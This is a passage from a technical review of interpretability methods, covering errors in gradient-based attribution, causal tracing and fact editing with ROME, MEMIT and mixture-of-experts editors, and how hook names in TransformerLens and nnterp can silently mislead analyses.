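The largest gains are in GPT-2, which has no gates, so the half rule cannot have caused them. In Qwen2 7B, the largest gated model tested, even RelP predicts the true effects poorly. A high correlation also shows only that the estimates have the right pattern, not the right size, since the correlation would still be 1 if every estimate were half the true effect.

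Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, support the view that the errors arise in many places. They found that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds to a patch, not from the curvature of the patched neuron's own activation function. Correcting estimates with that local curvature gave errors above 750%, worse than no correction. Their alternative adds a second-order term:

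    estimate = ∇M · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

Here M is the output measure, δ is the change in the activation, ∇M is the gradient and H is the matrix of second derivatives. For the product g × u, the second-order term removes the double counting exactly. Setting both factors to zero changes the product by −gu. The gradient alone estimates −2gu, and the second-order term adds back gu.

### Objections to frozen factors

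If a factor is frozen, no component gets credit for changing it. For example, if the attention weights are treated as constants, a previous-token head gets no credit for its effect on where an induction head attends. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* objects to the rule for this reason. Arora and colleagues could therefore have missed neurons that mainly direct attention, although their completeness score suggests that few such neurons matter for subject–verb agreement.

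Letting the gradient pass through the attention weights does not always recover the missing credit. Suppose two tokens each have a weight of 0.5 and a value of 1, and a third has almost no weight and a value of 0. Raising one of the first two scores only moves weight between equal values, so the output stays at 1 and the gradient is zero, but lowering both scores together would change the output. The same paper's method, GIM, addresses this by computing the backward pass as if the attention weights were more evenly spread. It also freezes the normalization scale and halves the gradient at multiplications.

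Freezing the normalization scale hides the effect of the confidence neurons described earlier, which act by changing that scale. Freezing the SiLU factor can give the wrong sign for neurons with negative gate values, because SiLU's slope is negative when the gate value g is below the point where SiLU reaches its minimum. At g = −3, the slope is −0.088, but the frozen factor is 0.047. RelP therefore gives the correct change in SiLU's output if g goes from −3 to 0, but the wrong sign for a small change around −3.

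The half rule works worst on matched prompts. Suppose the neuron in the earlier example has g = 3 in both the singular and the plural sentence, but u changes from 2 to −2. Its activation falls from 5.72 to −5.72, a change of 11.43 that comes entirely from component B. The plain gradient attributes all of this change to B, but RelP attributes only half, because it reserves the other half for A, which did not change. The proof that RelP's shares add up applies to a comparison with zero, but the main subject–verb experiment compared matched prompts. If this happened in two successive gated layers, RelP would attribute only a quarter of B's effect to B.

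This may be why GIM does badly at predicting the effect of patching a single component. Zhang and Wang measured errors for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. They did not test RelP. The second-order method in the table applies their correction in five steps.

| Model and task | Plain gradient | Integrated gradients | GIM | Second-order |
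|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 3.3 | 54.7 | 3.0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, names | 14.8 | 3.2 | 24.8 | 2.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B, facts | 51.7 | 40.6 | 77.7 | 40.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, names | 19.8 | Not run | 30.6 | 3.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, facts | 53.2 | Not run | 71.4 | 48.7 |

GIM did worse than the plain gradient on 12 of 13 tasks, although its developers report that it has the best results on the circuit track of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. Zhang and Wang attribute the contrast to GIM being designed to estimate the effect of changing several components together, while their test changes one at a time. Integrated gradients would have taken about 25 GPU-days per task on Llama because this version treats each head separately.

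A large error can also hide an important component. In GPT-2, one head that detects repeated words ranked 7th by its true effect on the names task but 27th by the plain gradient. The second-order correction moved it up to 12th. Yao and colleagues treat RelP scores as hypotheses and test the selected neurons by changing their activations in the real model. Such tests can identify neurons that were ranked too high, but they miss neurons ranked too low to be selected, unless the researcher also checks how much of the behaviour remains without the circuit.

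## Locating stored facts in the MLP layers

Activation patching experiments on GPT models in 2022 led to the well-known claim that language models store facts in their MLP layers, where researchers can find and edit them. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, still presents this as how language models recall facts in general. But the pattern is not mathematically guaranteed to hold in other models, and a 2025 comparison reported that Qwen2.5 relies more on attention.

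### Causal tracing on one sentence

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced a form of activation patching called causal tracing. Take the sentence "The Space Needle is in downtown", which GPT-2 XL completes with "Seattle". The method runs the model three times:

1. In the clean run, the model reads the sentence normally, and the researcher stores every internal value.
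2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the token vectors of "Space Needle". The noise is three times as large as the standard deviation of token vectors, and "Seattle" becomes less likely.
3. In the restoration run, the noise stays, but one internal value gets its clean value back, such as an MLP layer's output at the last token of the subject. The rest of the model then continues from there.

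The indirect effect is the probability of "Seattle" in the third run minus its probability in the second. If the probabilities in the three runs were 0.80, 0.05 and 0.45, the indirect effect would be 0.40, or 53% of the drop caused by the noise.

A large effect shows that the restored value contains enough information for the rest of the model to produce the answer. It doesn't show that the restored layer stored the fact, because later layers may have looked it up.

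Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 statements in GPT-2 XL. Adding noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at the last subject token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt.

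Meng and colleagues also restored the clean residual stream at one layer while severing the later MLP layers, which means holding their outputs at that token at their corrupted values. Restoring the lowest layers then had little effect, while restoring higher layers still worked, so the MLP layers in between had to process the subject first. Severing attention produced no such change. They proposed that the middle MLP layers recall properties of the subject and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt. This fits the older idea of MLP layers as key-value memories.

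### Editing a fact

If an MLP layer works as a memory, changing one of its entries should change a fact. The editing method from the same work, ROME, changes only the output matrix W of one MLP layer:

    W_new = W + (v* − W k*) (C⁻¹ k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹ k*)ᵀ k*)

Here k* is the vector of neuron activations at the last subject token, averaged over several contexts. The vector v* is an output, found by gradient descent, that makes the model give the new answer, such as "Paris" for the Space Needle. C is a matrix of activation statistics from ordinary text, which helps keep the edit from disturbing other memories. Multiplying W_new by k* gives exactly v*.

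ROME succeeded on 99.8% of edits in a standard test on GPT-2 XL. But ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer succeeded on 99.6%, so a high success rate alone is weak evidence about where the fact was stored. A follow-up method, MEMIT, spreads the change over several MLP layers and can insert thousands of facts at once.

The algebra used to edit stored facts still works with gated neurons, because the output matrix still multiplies the activations linearly. Output normalization is a bigger obstacle. MEMIT computes a change to the residual stream on the assumption that the MLP layers can add it directly, but Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 normalize each MLP layer's output before adding it.

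### Seventeen models compared

*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) repeated the tracing on five GPT models, three Llama models, five Qwen2.5 models and four DeepSeek-R1 distillations. It used 100 facts that the models already predicted correctly and focused on the last subject token.

Their restoration test follows the 2022 method. Their severing test starts from a restored state, then puts back the corrupted output of an attention or MLP layer. They chose the layers where the restoration effect was most concentrated and measured how much of the effect disappeared.

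The third test, knockout, sets the attention or MLP outputs at the last subject token to zero in five consecutive blocks. It then checks how many of the model's top 50 output tokens are close in meaning to words from Wikipedia passages about the subject.

The table shows the four models in the main comparison.

| Model | Early layers that stand out in restoration | Effect lost by severing attention | Effect lost by severing MLP | Early layers that stand out in knockout |
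|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | MLP | 31.3% | 69.5% | MLP |
| Llama 3.2 1B | MLP | 10.8% | 89.4% | MLP |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Attention | 8.3% | 83.6% | Attention |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | Attention | −0.1% | 83.6% | Attention |

The division is less clear in the other thirteen models. In the wider Qwen family, restoration shows that both attention and MLP layers contribute. GPT-2 Large also has a substantial early-attention effect. Llama 3.2 3B has no clear attention effect in the restoration test, yet knocking out its early attention layers reduces its performance. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen distillation gave inconsistent knockout results.

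### Why restoration and severing disagree

In the severing test, Qwen resembles Llama in that its MLP layers matter far more than its attention layers, and GPT-2 XL is the model most sensitive to severing attention. Choe and colleagues distrust this test for attention because, they argue, information can take other routes around a severed attention layer, while severing an MLP layer blocks the only processing of that kind at that token. They therefore resolve the conflict between the tests by giving more weight to knockout, which agrees with restoration, and conclude that Qwen stores many of its facts in early attention layers.

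Both results could also be correct if attention delivers information that the MLP layers need. Restoring an early attention output gives the later MLP layers a cleaner representation of the subject, which they can then use to retrieve the fact. In the restoration test, the whole recovery counts as an effect of attention. In the severing test, the restored residual stream may already contain what attention delivered, so blocking attention has little effect, while blocking the MLP layers prevents the lookup.

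Knockout cannot distinguish between these explanations. If early attention only helps the model recognize the subject, removing that attention would still make words related to the subject less likely. The score also counts any related word, so it doesn't measure recall of a particular fact. And knockout replaces outputs with zero, which may disrupt the model in other ways.

*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found such a division of work between attention and MLP layers in LLaDA-8B, which fills in masked words. Restoring the first attention layer alone gave a recovery score of 0.24, restoring the second to ninth MLP layers gave 0.78, and restoring both gave 0.94. This is consistent with the idea that MLP layers use attention's output to look up the fact.

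Choe and colleagues repeated the restoration test with 100 single-token subjects to check whether attention is important in Qwen because it combines the tokens of a long name. The difference between the families remained, so combining several subject tokens is not the reason, though an attention layer can still pass on a transformed copy of the subject's own vector. The results support a larger role for early attention in Qwen2.5, but they do not show that the facts are stored there.

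### Is the difference architectural?

Choe and colleagues attribute the difference to architecture, but they tested fewer independent designs than the four family names suggest. The DeepSeek models in the study are Qwen or Llama models trained further on the output of DeepSeek-R1, and eight of the seventeen models descend from Qwen2.5. The distilled Llama 8B model follows the Llama pattern, and the distilled Qwen models mostly resemble Qwen.

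The designs themselves do not offer an obvious cause either:

| Property | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated MLP layers | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Normalization | LayerNorm | RMSNorm | RMSNorm | RMSNorm |
| Positions | Added vectors | Rotary | Rotary | Rotary |
| Keys and values | Separate | Shared | Shared | Shared |
| Biases on queries and keys | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
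| Neurons per MLP layer | 6,400 | 14,336 | 8,960 | 13,824 |
| Attention heads in total | 1,200 | 1,024 | 336 | 1,920 |
| Vocabulary size | 50,257 | 128,256 | 151,936 | 152,064 |
| Early layers that stand out | MLP | MLP | Attention | Attention |

Llama and Qwen2.5 share gated MLP layers, RMSNorm, rotary positions and grouped keys, so none of these alone can explain why the two models differ. Choe and colleagues found no consistent relationship with MLP width or the number of heads. Vocabulary size does separate the models in the table, but Llama behaves like GPT-2 even though its vocabulary is much closer in size to Qwen's.

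Qwen2.5 adds learned biases to its attention queries, keys and values, and Llama 3 does not. GPT-2 also has these biases, so they are not a sufficient explanation on their own, but they might matter in combination with rotary positions. Pythia has both and could help test this, but it was not in the study. Qwen3 could also help because it dropped the biases and introduced QK-norm.

**Training data.** The Qwen and Llama families learned from different text, and no experiment has trained both designs on the same data. Later training seems to matter less. The distillations are evidence for this, and so is Dream, a model that started from Qwen2.5's weights and then learned to fill in masked words. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) reports a secondary early-attention effect in both Qwen2.5 7B and Dream. The effect therefore survived a change of training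 objective, but we would expect that whether it came from the original training or from the design.

Model size alone is unlikely to cause the attention effect, since the effect occurs in Qwen models from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters but not in Llama 3.1 8B.

Noise of three standard deviations may not damage the subject equally in every model. But Park and Jo used the same multiple and still found that MLP layers were the main early site in Qwen2.5 7B, as in Llama 3 8B. Their study uses different facts and scales the effects differently, so it is not an exact replication. A better test would repeat the comparison between attention and MLP layers, but swap in another subject's name instead of adding noise.

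Early attention effects also occur outside Qwen. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) compared language models with versions that also process images. It found that early attention and MLP layers both mattered at the subject's tokens in every language model it tested, so Qwen and Llama may differ only in degree.

### Finding a fact and choosing where to edit it

Even in GPT-2 XL, tracing does not reliably identify one layer. In *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) traced the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris using three wordings, and the strongest layer was 16 for one, 12 for another and 20 for the third. These are only a few examples, but they agree with a broader result from Hase and colleagues (2023), who found that the best layer to edit is largely unrelated to the layer that tracing identifies.

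An edit can also produce the intended answer through a different process, rather than simply replacing the old fact. Benz and colleagues used ROME to change Elon Musk's birthplace to Germany in GPT-2 XL. The logit lens then showed "Germany" as the top token from layer 24. In the original model, the first sign of South Africa among the top ten tokens came at layer 39.

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, examined recall in two newer models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. For 2,000 facts per model, they looked for the earliest layer after which they could hold the subject's vectors fixed without changing the answer. The average was layer 4.6 in Llama and 8.0 in Qwen. Each layer here includes both attention and MLP, so the study cannot show which matters more.

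They then searched for a small set of blocks that could produce the answer, giving the skipped blocks values from a different subject. For example, a prompt about Angela Merkel's mother tongue would get values from the same prompt about Bill Gates. The sets averaged 5.9 steps in Llama and 8.0 in Qwen, counting the token vector as one step. A third of the sets in Llama and 79% in Qwen skipped at least one block along the way.

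More than 80% of facts in each model also had a different set that worked. These alternatives were longer and reached later blocks. It is unclear whether the models use them in ordinary runs, because the intervention itself may have caused the models to use them.

Hochman and colleagues suggest that editing and tracing give conflicting results because recall takes several necessary steps, so an edit can succeed by changing any of them, wherever the knowledge comes from. Their results also fit poorly with the idea that a fact is stored in one MLP layer, though the 2022 account already allowed for several layers contributing.

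### The old editing recipe on current models

Editing facts in the MLP layers still works, both one at a time and in moderate batches. Park and Jo applied MEMIT to these layers in Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, using 200 facts for each answer length. The edits succeeded for 98% of one-token answers in Llama and 100% in Qwen. For four-token answers, the rates were 89% and 95%. Choe and colleagues had advised targeting attention more than MLP layers when editing Qwen, but Park and Jo's results give no sign that editing its MLP layers is a problem.

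The best layers to edit differ between models. Park and Jo tried every group of four consecutive layers and chose layers 1 to 4 for Llama and 7 to 10 for Qwen. They warn that earlier default settings do not transfer reliably between models. Someone who copied the layer numbers from one family to the other could get poor results and wrongly conclude that the method had failed.

Success rates also depend on how strict the test is. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) compared the usual editing benchmarks with tests closer to real use. On one measure, ROME's score on Llama 3 8B fell from 0.996 to 0.820, and MEMIT's from 0.982 to 0.803. Each edit started from the original model, so damage from earlier edits did not cause the drop.

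Long sequences of edits are much harder. *ALOE* (2026) applied up to 1,301 edits in a row. On Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, ROME and MEMIT lost almost all their ability to insert new facts on one benchmark. On Qwen3 8B they kept working, but ROME's score for leaving unrelated facts unchanged was at most 0.20. AlphaEdit, a later method that restricts changes to directions that known facts do not use, did better overall, but its score for unrelated facts still fell to between 0.33 and 0.58 on Llama 3.1.

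Damage can begin within the first ten edits. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that ten ROME edits lowered accuracy from 46.1% to 43.3% on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge and reasoning test, and from 36.4% to 31.0% on a set of competition mathematics problems.

These failures also occur in older designs. Benz and colleagues made a single ROME edit to GPT-2 XL that changed the stored location of China to Antarctica, and perplexity rose fiftyfold. The cause was the denominator in the ROME formula, which can become so small that the change to the weights is enormous. This tends to happen when the subject is a single token at the start of the prompt. A corrected version of ROME avoids this collapse.

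### Mixture-of-experts models

Many current models no longer have one MLP layer per block to edit. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, a router chooses 8 of 128 experts for each token and adds their outputs with different weights:

    output = Σ_n g_n W_n k_n

In a mixture-of-experts layer, each expert n has its own output matrix W_n and activations k_n, and the router weights its output by g_n. A fact's "key" is therefore divided among several experts. Editing one expert may have little effect if its weight is small, while solving for all 128 at once takes too much compute. Changing one layer also alters the input to later routers, which may then select different experts.

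In *MoEEdit*, Gu, Wei and colleagues (2026) developed an editor for this case. It updates one expert at a time and removes the part of each change that would affect a sample of other facts. They made 1,000 edits in batches of 50 and compared their method with several editors designed for ordinary models. The table gives percentages for CounterFact, a benchmark of invented facts. Of the older editors, UnKE had the best average score on this benchmark when editing Qwen3-30B-A3B.

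| Model | Editor | New fact given | New fact given after rephrasing | Unrelated facts preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | UnKE | 89.3 | 82.9 | 48.2 |
| | MoEEdit | 99.3 | 94.1 | 81.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | UnKE | 78.0 | 44.4 | 73.9 |
| | MoEEdit | 95.9 | 44.1 | 81.1 |

GPT-OSS still failed to give the new fact for more than half of the rephrased questions, so many of the edits depended on the original wording.

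Gu and colleagues also measured the overlap between the experts chosen before and after editing, dividing the number in both sets by the number in either. UnKE scored about 0.45 in Qwen3's later layers, equivalent to replacing three of the eight experts chosen for each token. MoEEdit scored about 0.88, or roughly one replacement for every two tokens. The comparison did not include ROME or MEMIT, so it does not show how much the original methods would change the choice of experts.

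*Scalable Knowledge Editing for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs via Tensor-Structured Updates* (2026) names MoEEdit as the only earlier editing method made for mixture-of-experts models. Successful edits do not show where the facts were stored, and a comparison of attention and expert layers like the one by Choe and colleagues still appears to be missing. Causal tracing would also need care, because adding noise to the subject can change which experts the router selects. The corrupted run may then never use the expert whose clean output a researcher wants to restore.

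## How software hides a failed assumption, and which tests reveal it

Researchers usually read a model's internal values through a software library. The library gives every model the same named access points, called hooks, so a script written for GPT-2 also runs on Llama. If the script depends on a property that Llama lacks, it normally still receives vectors of the expected shape and returns a number. The model's predictions look right too, because the mistake is only in the analysis.

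### Loading a model into a common template

TransformerLens, a library Neel Nanda created to study GPT-2-style models, now loads more than 9,000 models from over 50 architecture families. Before version 3, it rebuilt each model using the library's own components. The migration guide calls any difference between the rebuilt model and the original "a latent source of bugs". Version 3 instead runs the original Hugging Face code and attaches hooks to it. *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025), a smaller library, also keeps the original code and gives its parts uniform names.

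This change removes many conversion errors, but the new loader leaves the weights as they are by default, whereas the old one folded the normalization gains into the next weight matrix and centred the weights. Suppose a component adds (1, 1) to the final stream, the gains are (2, 0.5), and a word's row in the output matrix is (1, −1). Before the division by the scale, the component contributes 2 − 0.5, or 1.5, to the word's logit. An old script that relies on folded weights takes the dot product of (1, 1) and (1, −1) and gets 0. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* warns that raw weights produce "different (wrong) attributions" and gives a command that restores the old processing. A researcher who forgets the command gets wrong attributions even though the model's predictions are still correct.

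### What comparing outputs can catch

The GPT-2 model without LayerNorm shows how a loader can undo a change to a model. Heimersheim released it in the standard GPT-2 format, which has no switch for turning normalization off. The release therefore kept the LayerNorms but gave them settings that cancel the division. The tiny constant in the denominator became 10¹², and the gain became 10⁶:

    10⁶ × (x − mean) / √(variance + 10¹²) ≈ x − mean

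When TransformerLens loaded the model, it overwrote the constant with its own value. This restored the division, and the gain then multiplied the normalized vector by a million. To fix this, Heimersheim's loading code reset the constant to 10¹² in every normalization, then compared the loaded model's logits with the original's.

Comparing logits works here because the error changes the model's predictions. TransformerLens' *Debugging Numerical Divergence* lists other errors that this comparison can expose:

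| What differs from the original model | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| All logits, although queries, keys and values are close | Wrong speed of rotation in the rotary positions |
| Attention output, although queries, keys and values match | Wrong number of shared key sets, or heads split wrongly |
| Residual stream, by a constant factor | Gain of 1 + γ read as γ |
| First MLP layer, although the gate matches | Gated layer set up as a plain one |

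Rounding also causes small differences. In 32-bit arithmetic they are typically below 0.00005, and the guide treats anything from 0.0001 upwards as suspicious. Repeating the comparison in 64-bit arithmetic shows whether a difference comes from rounding or a bug, because only a rounding error shrinks, by about eight orders of magnitude. In mixture-of-experts models, a tiny difference can make the router choose another expert, so TransformerLens' *Special Cases* recommends using higher precision or leaving out the weight processing.

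### Correct outputs, misleading names

A library that runs a model's original code will match the model's outputs almost by construction, so the match doesn't show that a hook returns the value it is named for.

**Gated layers.** According to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components package*, hook_pre returns the dot product of a neuron's input vector with x in a plain MLP layer. In a gated layer, it returns the gate vector's dot product with x, and hook_pre_linear returns the linear input. But TransformerLens' *Architecture Adapter Specification* assigns the plain component to Qwen2 and Qwen3, although their layers are gated. Unless the code for those models overrides the name, hook_pre returns the gate vector's dot product in Llama and the linear input in Qwen. If a neuron's gate vector has a dot product of −3 and its linear input is 2, a script that counts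 positive values of hook_pre would count the neuron as inactive in Llama and active in Qwen. A researcher can check for this by applying SiLU to the supposed gate value, multiplying the result by the other factor, and comparing the product with the stored activation.

The hooks inside a gated layer also run only in the compatibility mode with processed weights. In the default mode, an ablation attached to one of them would never run, so the neuron would appear to have no effect.

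TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing module* tells users to disable bias folding and centring when they fold an RMSNorm. Hook names can cause a less obvious error. Researchers who want to freeze the normalization need its divisor, which the old loader stored as hook_scale, but TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* lists hook_scale as another name for the normalized vector. If the code follows that page, an old script will divide each contribution by the normalized vector, entry by entry, and no error will appear because the shapes match. The same page also defines hook_resid_mid as the attention layer's output, while the component reference defines it as the residual stream after that output has been added.

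**Sandwich norm and output normalization.** In TransformerLens, the default name for an attention layer's output points to the raw output. In a sandwich-norm model, the residual stream receives the normalized output, so anyone adding support for one has to redirect the name. If they forget, the predictions stay correct, but the layer contributions no longer sum to the residual stream. For OLMo 2, some hooks that normally return a layer's input before normalization instead return the stream after attention.

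Google's Gemma 3n uses a design called AltUp, which keeps four parallel residual streams per token. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.supported_architectures.gemma3n module* gives it a separate block type. The new hook names return all four streams, but the old residual-stream names return only the currently active one. A logit lens script written for GPT-2 therefore runs on Gemma 3n but reads only a quarter of what the block passes on. The library's checks for this model also leave out weight processing. As of May 2026, TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.supported_architectures package* listed DeepSeek-V3 but not the four-stream DeepSeek-V4.

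### Warnings and refusals

TransformerLens does prevent some mistakes. Its old loader, whose code appears in *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py* (2026), prints a warning and switches off folding and centring for OLMo 2. It skips folding for mixture-of-experts models and refuses to load T5 or BERT, which need other classes. It also rejects requests to edit the attention input separately for each head in models with shared keys. The new loader doesn't offer the usual query, key and value matrices for DeepSeek-V3, whose attention compresses keys and values together.

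These protections work only if someone foresaw the problem. The OLMo 2 check looks for the architecture's name rather than its update equation, so another model with the same equation needs its own check. The test run recorded on 9 May 2026 executed 66% of the statements in the loader's file. It did not run that file's lines for RMSNorm, OLMo 2 or mixture-of-experts models, though other tests may cover them.

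nnterp runs four tests whenever it loads a model. They check that outputs have the expected shapes, that attention weights sum to 1, that interventions change the output, and that skipping layers preserves causality. They proved useful when Hugging Face changed its code so that Llama and Qwen layers returned a tensor, a single array of numbers, instead of a tuple, a list of separate items. Taking the first item of the tuple gives the stream for every prompt in a batch, while taking the first item of the tensor gives only the first prompt's. Dumas reports that the change caused silent bugs in many experiments, and that nnterp's tests caught it on the first day.

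Dumas describes the tests as "sanity checks rather than formal correctness guarantees". All four could pass on Gemma 3 while a researcher adds up the wrong vectors, because nnterp's standard attention output comes before the second normalization. Dumas lists access to the activations inside MLP layers as future work, so nnterp does not yet have a standard name for them that could lead researchers to confuse the two factors of a gated neuron. The library's list of tested models includes no multi-stream design.

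### Four stronger tests

A researcher can test the analysis itself with a few extra measurements:

1. Do the contributions add up to the logit? The sum should include the token vector and any biases. A mismatch reveals a missing gain, a raw output used in place of a normalized one, or a stream left out. This is how the mistake in the OLMo-3 refusal study would show up, since its contributions came to three times the correct total. Gemma 2 also passes its logits through a cap, so there the sum should match the logit before the cap.
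2. Does an attribution agree with an ablation? Contributions can add up exactly and still predict removal badly, as they do for GPT-2's attention heads. Ablating a few components with high, middling and low attributions can expose rescaling, double counting in gradients, and compensation by later layers. An effect of exactly zero suggests that the ablation never ran.
3. Do a neuron's most negative examples suggest a different description from its most positive ones? If so, a label based on one end is incomplete. For gated neurons there is also a mechanical version: reverse the signs of the input and output vectors, which leaves the model's outputs unchanged, and see whether the conclusion changes.
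4. Does a control with the same overall damage lose the same abilities? The perplexity-matched control in the grammar experiments was a test of this kind. It can show that a loss comes from general damage rather than from the chosen neurons, which a comparison with an equal number of random neurons can miss.

The first test needs only one run of the model, so there is little reason to skip it. The others take more work, and each can miss errors that another would catch. For instance, the sum test might miss a wrong hook name if the analysis uses that hook only to label neurons.

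### What different studies can prove about architecture

Even a correct measurement doesn't show that a model's design caused the result. Comparing model families is the weakest way to test whether it did, because families such as Llama and Qwen differ in training data as well as in several parts of their design. A single exception is enough to refute a universal claim, but the comparison can't show which difference produced the exception.

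Changing one component of a trained model is more informative, provided that a control copy gets the same extra training. On OpenWebText, the text used for fine-tuning, Heimersheim's best version of GPT-2 Small without LayerNorm had a loss of 3.000, while a copy that kept LayerNorm and had the same training reached 2.966. Removing LayerNorm therefore raised the loss by 0.034. Comparing only with the original model, which had a loss of 3.095, would have made the removal look like an improvement.

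The result also depends on how the researcher makes the change. Heimersheim's early version, which removed many LayerNorms at once, ended at 3.130. Someone who had tried only that schedule would have thought GPT-2 depended on normalization much more than it does. The model also adapts during the extra training, so it may end up working differently inside. Heimersheim says it is unknown whether findings about the altered model apply to the original.

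To show that a design choice causes a difference, researchers need to train matched models that differ only in that choice. *ReLU Strikes Back* did this for activation functions in 2023 and found a clear effect on sparsity. Few recent experiments of this kind measure interpretability. *mHC interp 1 previous token heads become attention sinks*, a blog post, examines models trained with DeepSeek's constrained hyper-connections and with a variant called mHC-lite. Different streams favoured different tokens under mHC-lite but not under the original design. The post also reports attention heads with several roles, but leaves ruling out noise in that result as a next step.

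The closest example with usable numbers is Dam and Gopalakrishnan's experiment on Qwen2.5 0.5B. The cosine between neighbouring layers' contributions ended at 0.02 in the copy without the negative part of SiLU and at −0.17 in the equally trained control. Both copies started from an already trained SwiGLU model, so the experiment doesn't show what a model would learn if it never had the negative part.

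No one appears to have trained ReLU and SwiGLU models from scratch on the same data and compared how well people can label their neurons. The experiment would need several runs of each design, since a single pair of models could differ because of random initialization alone.
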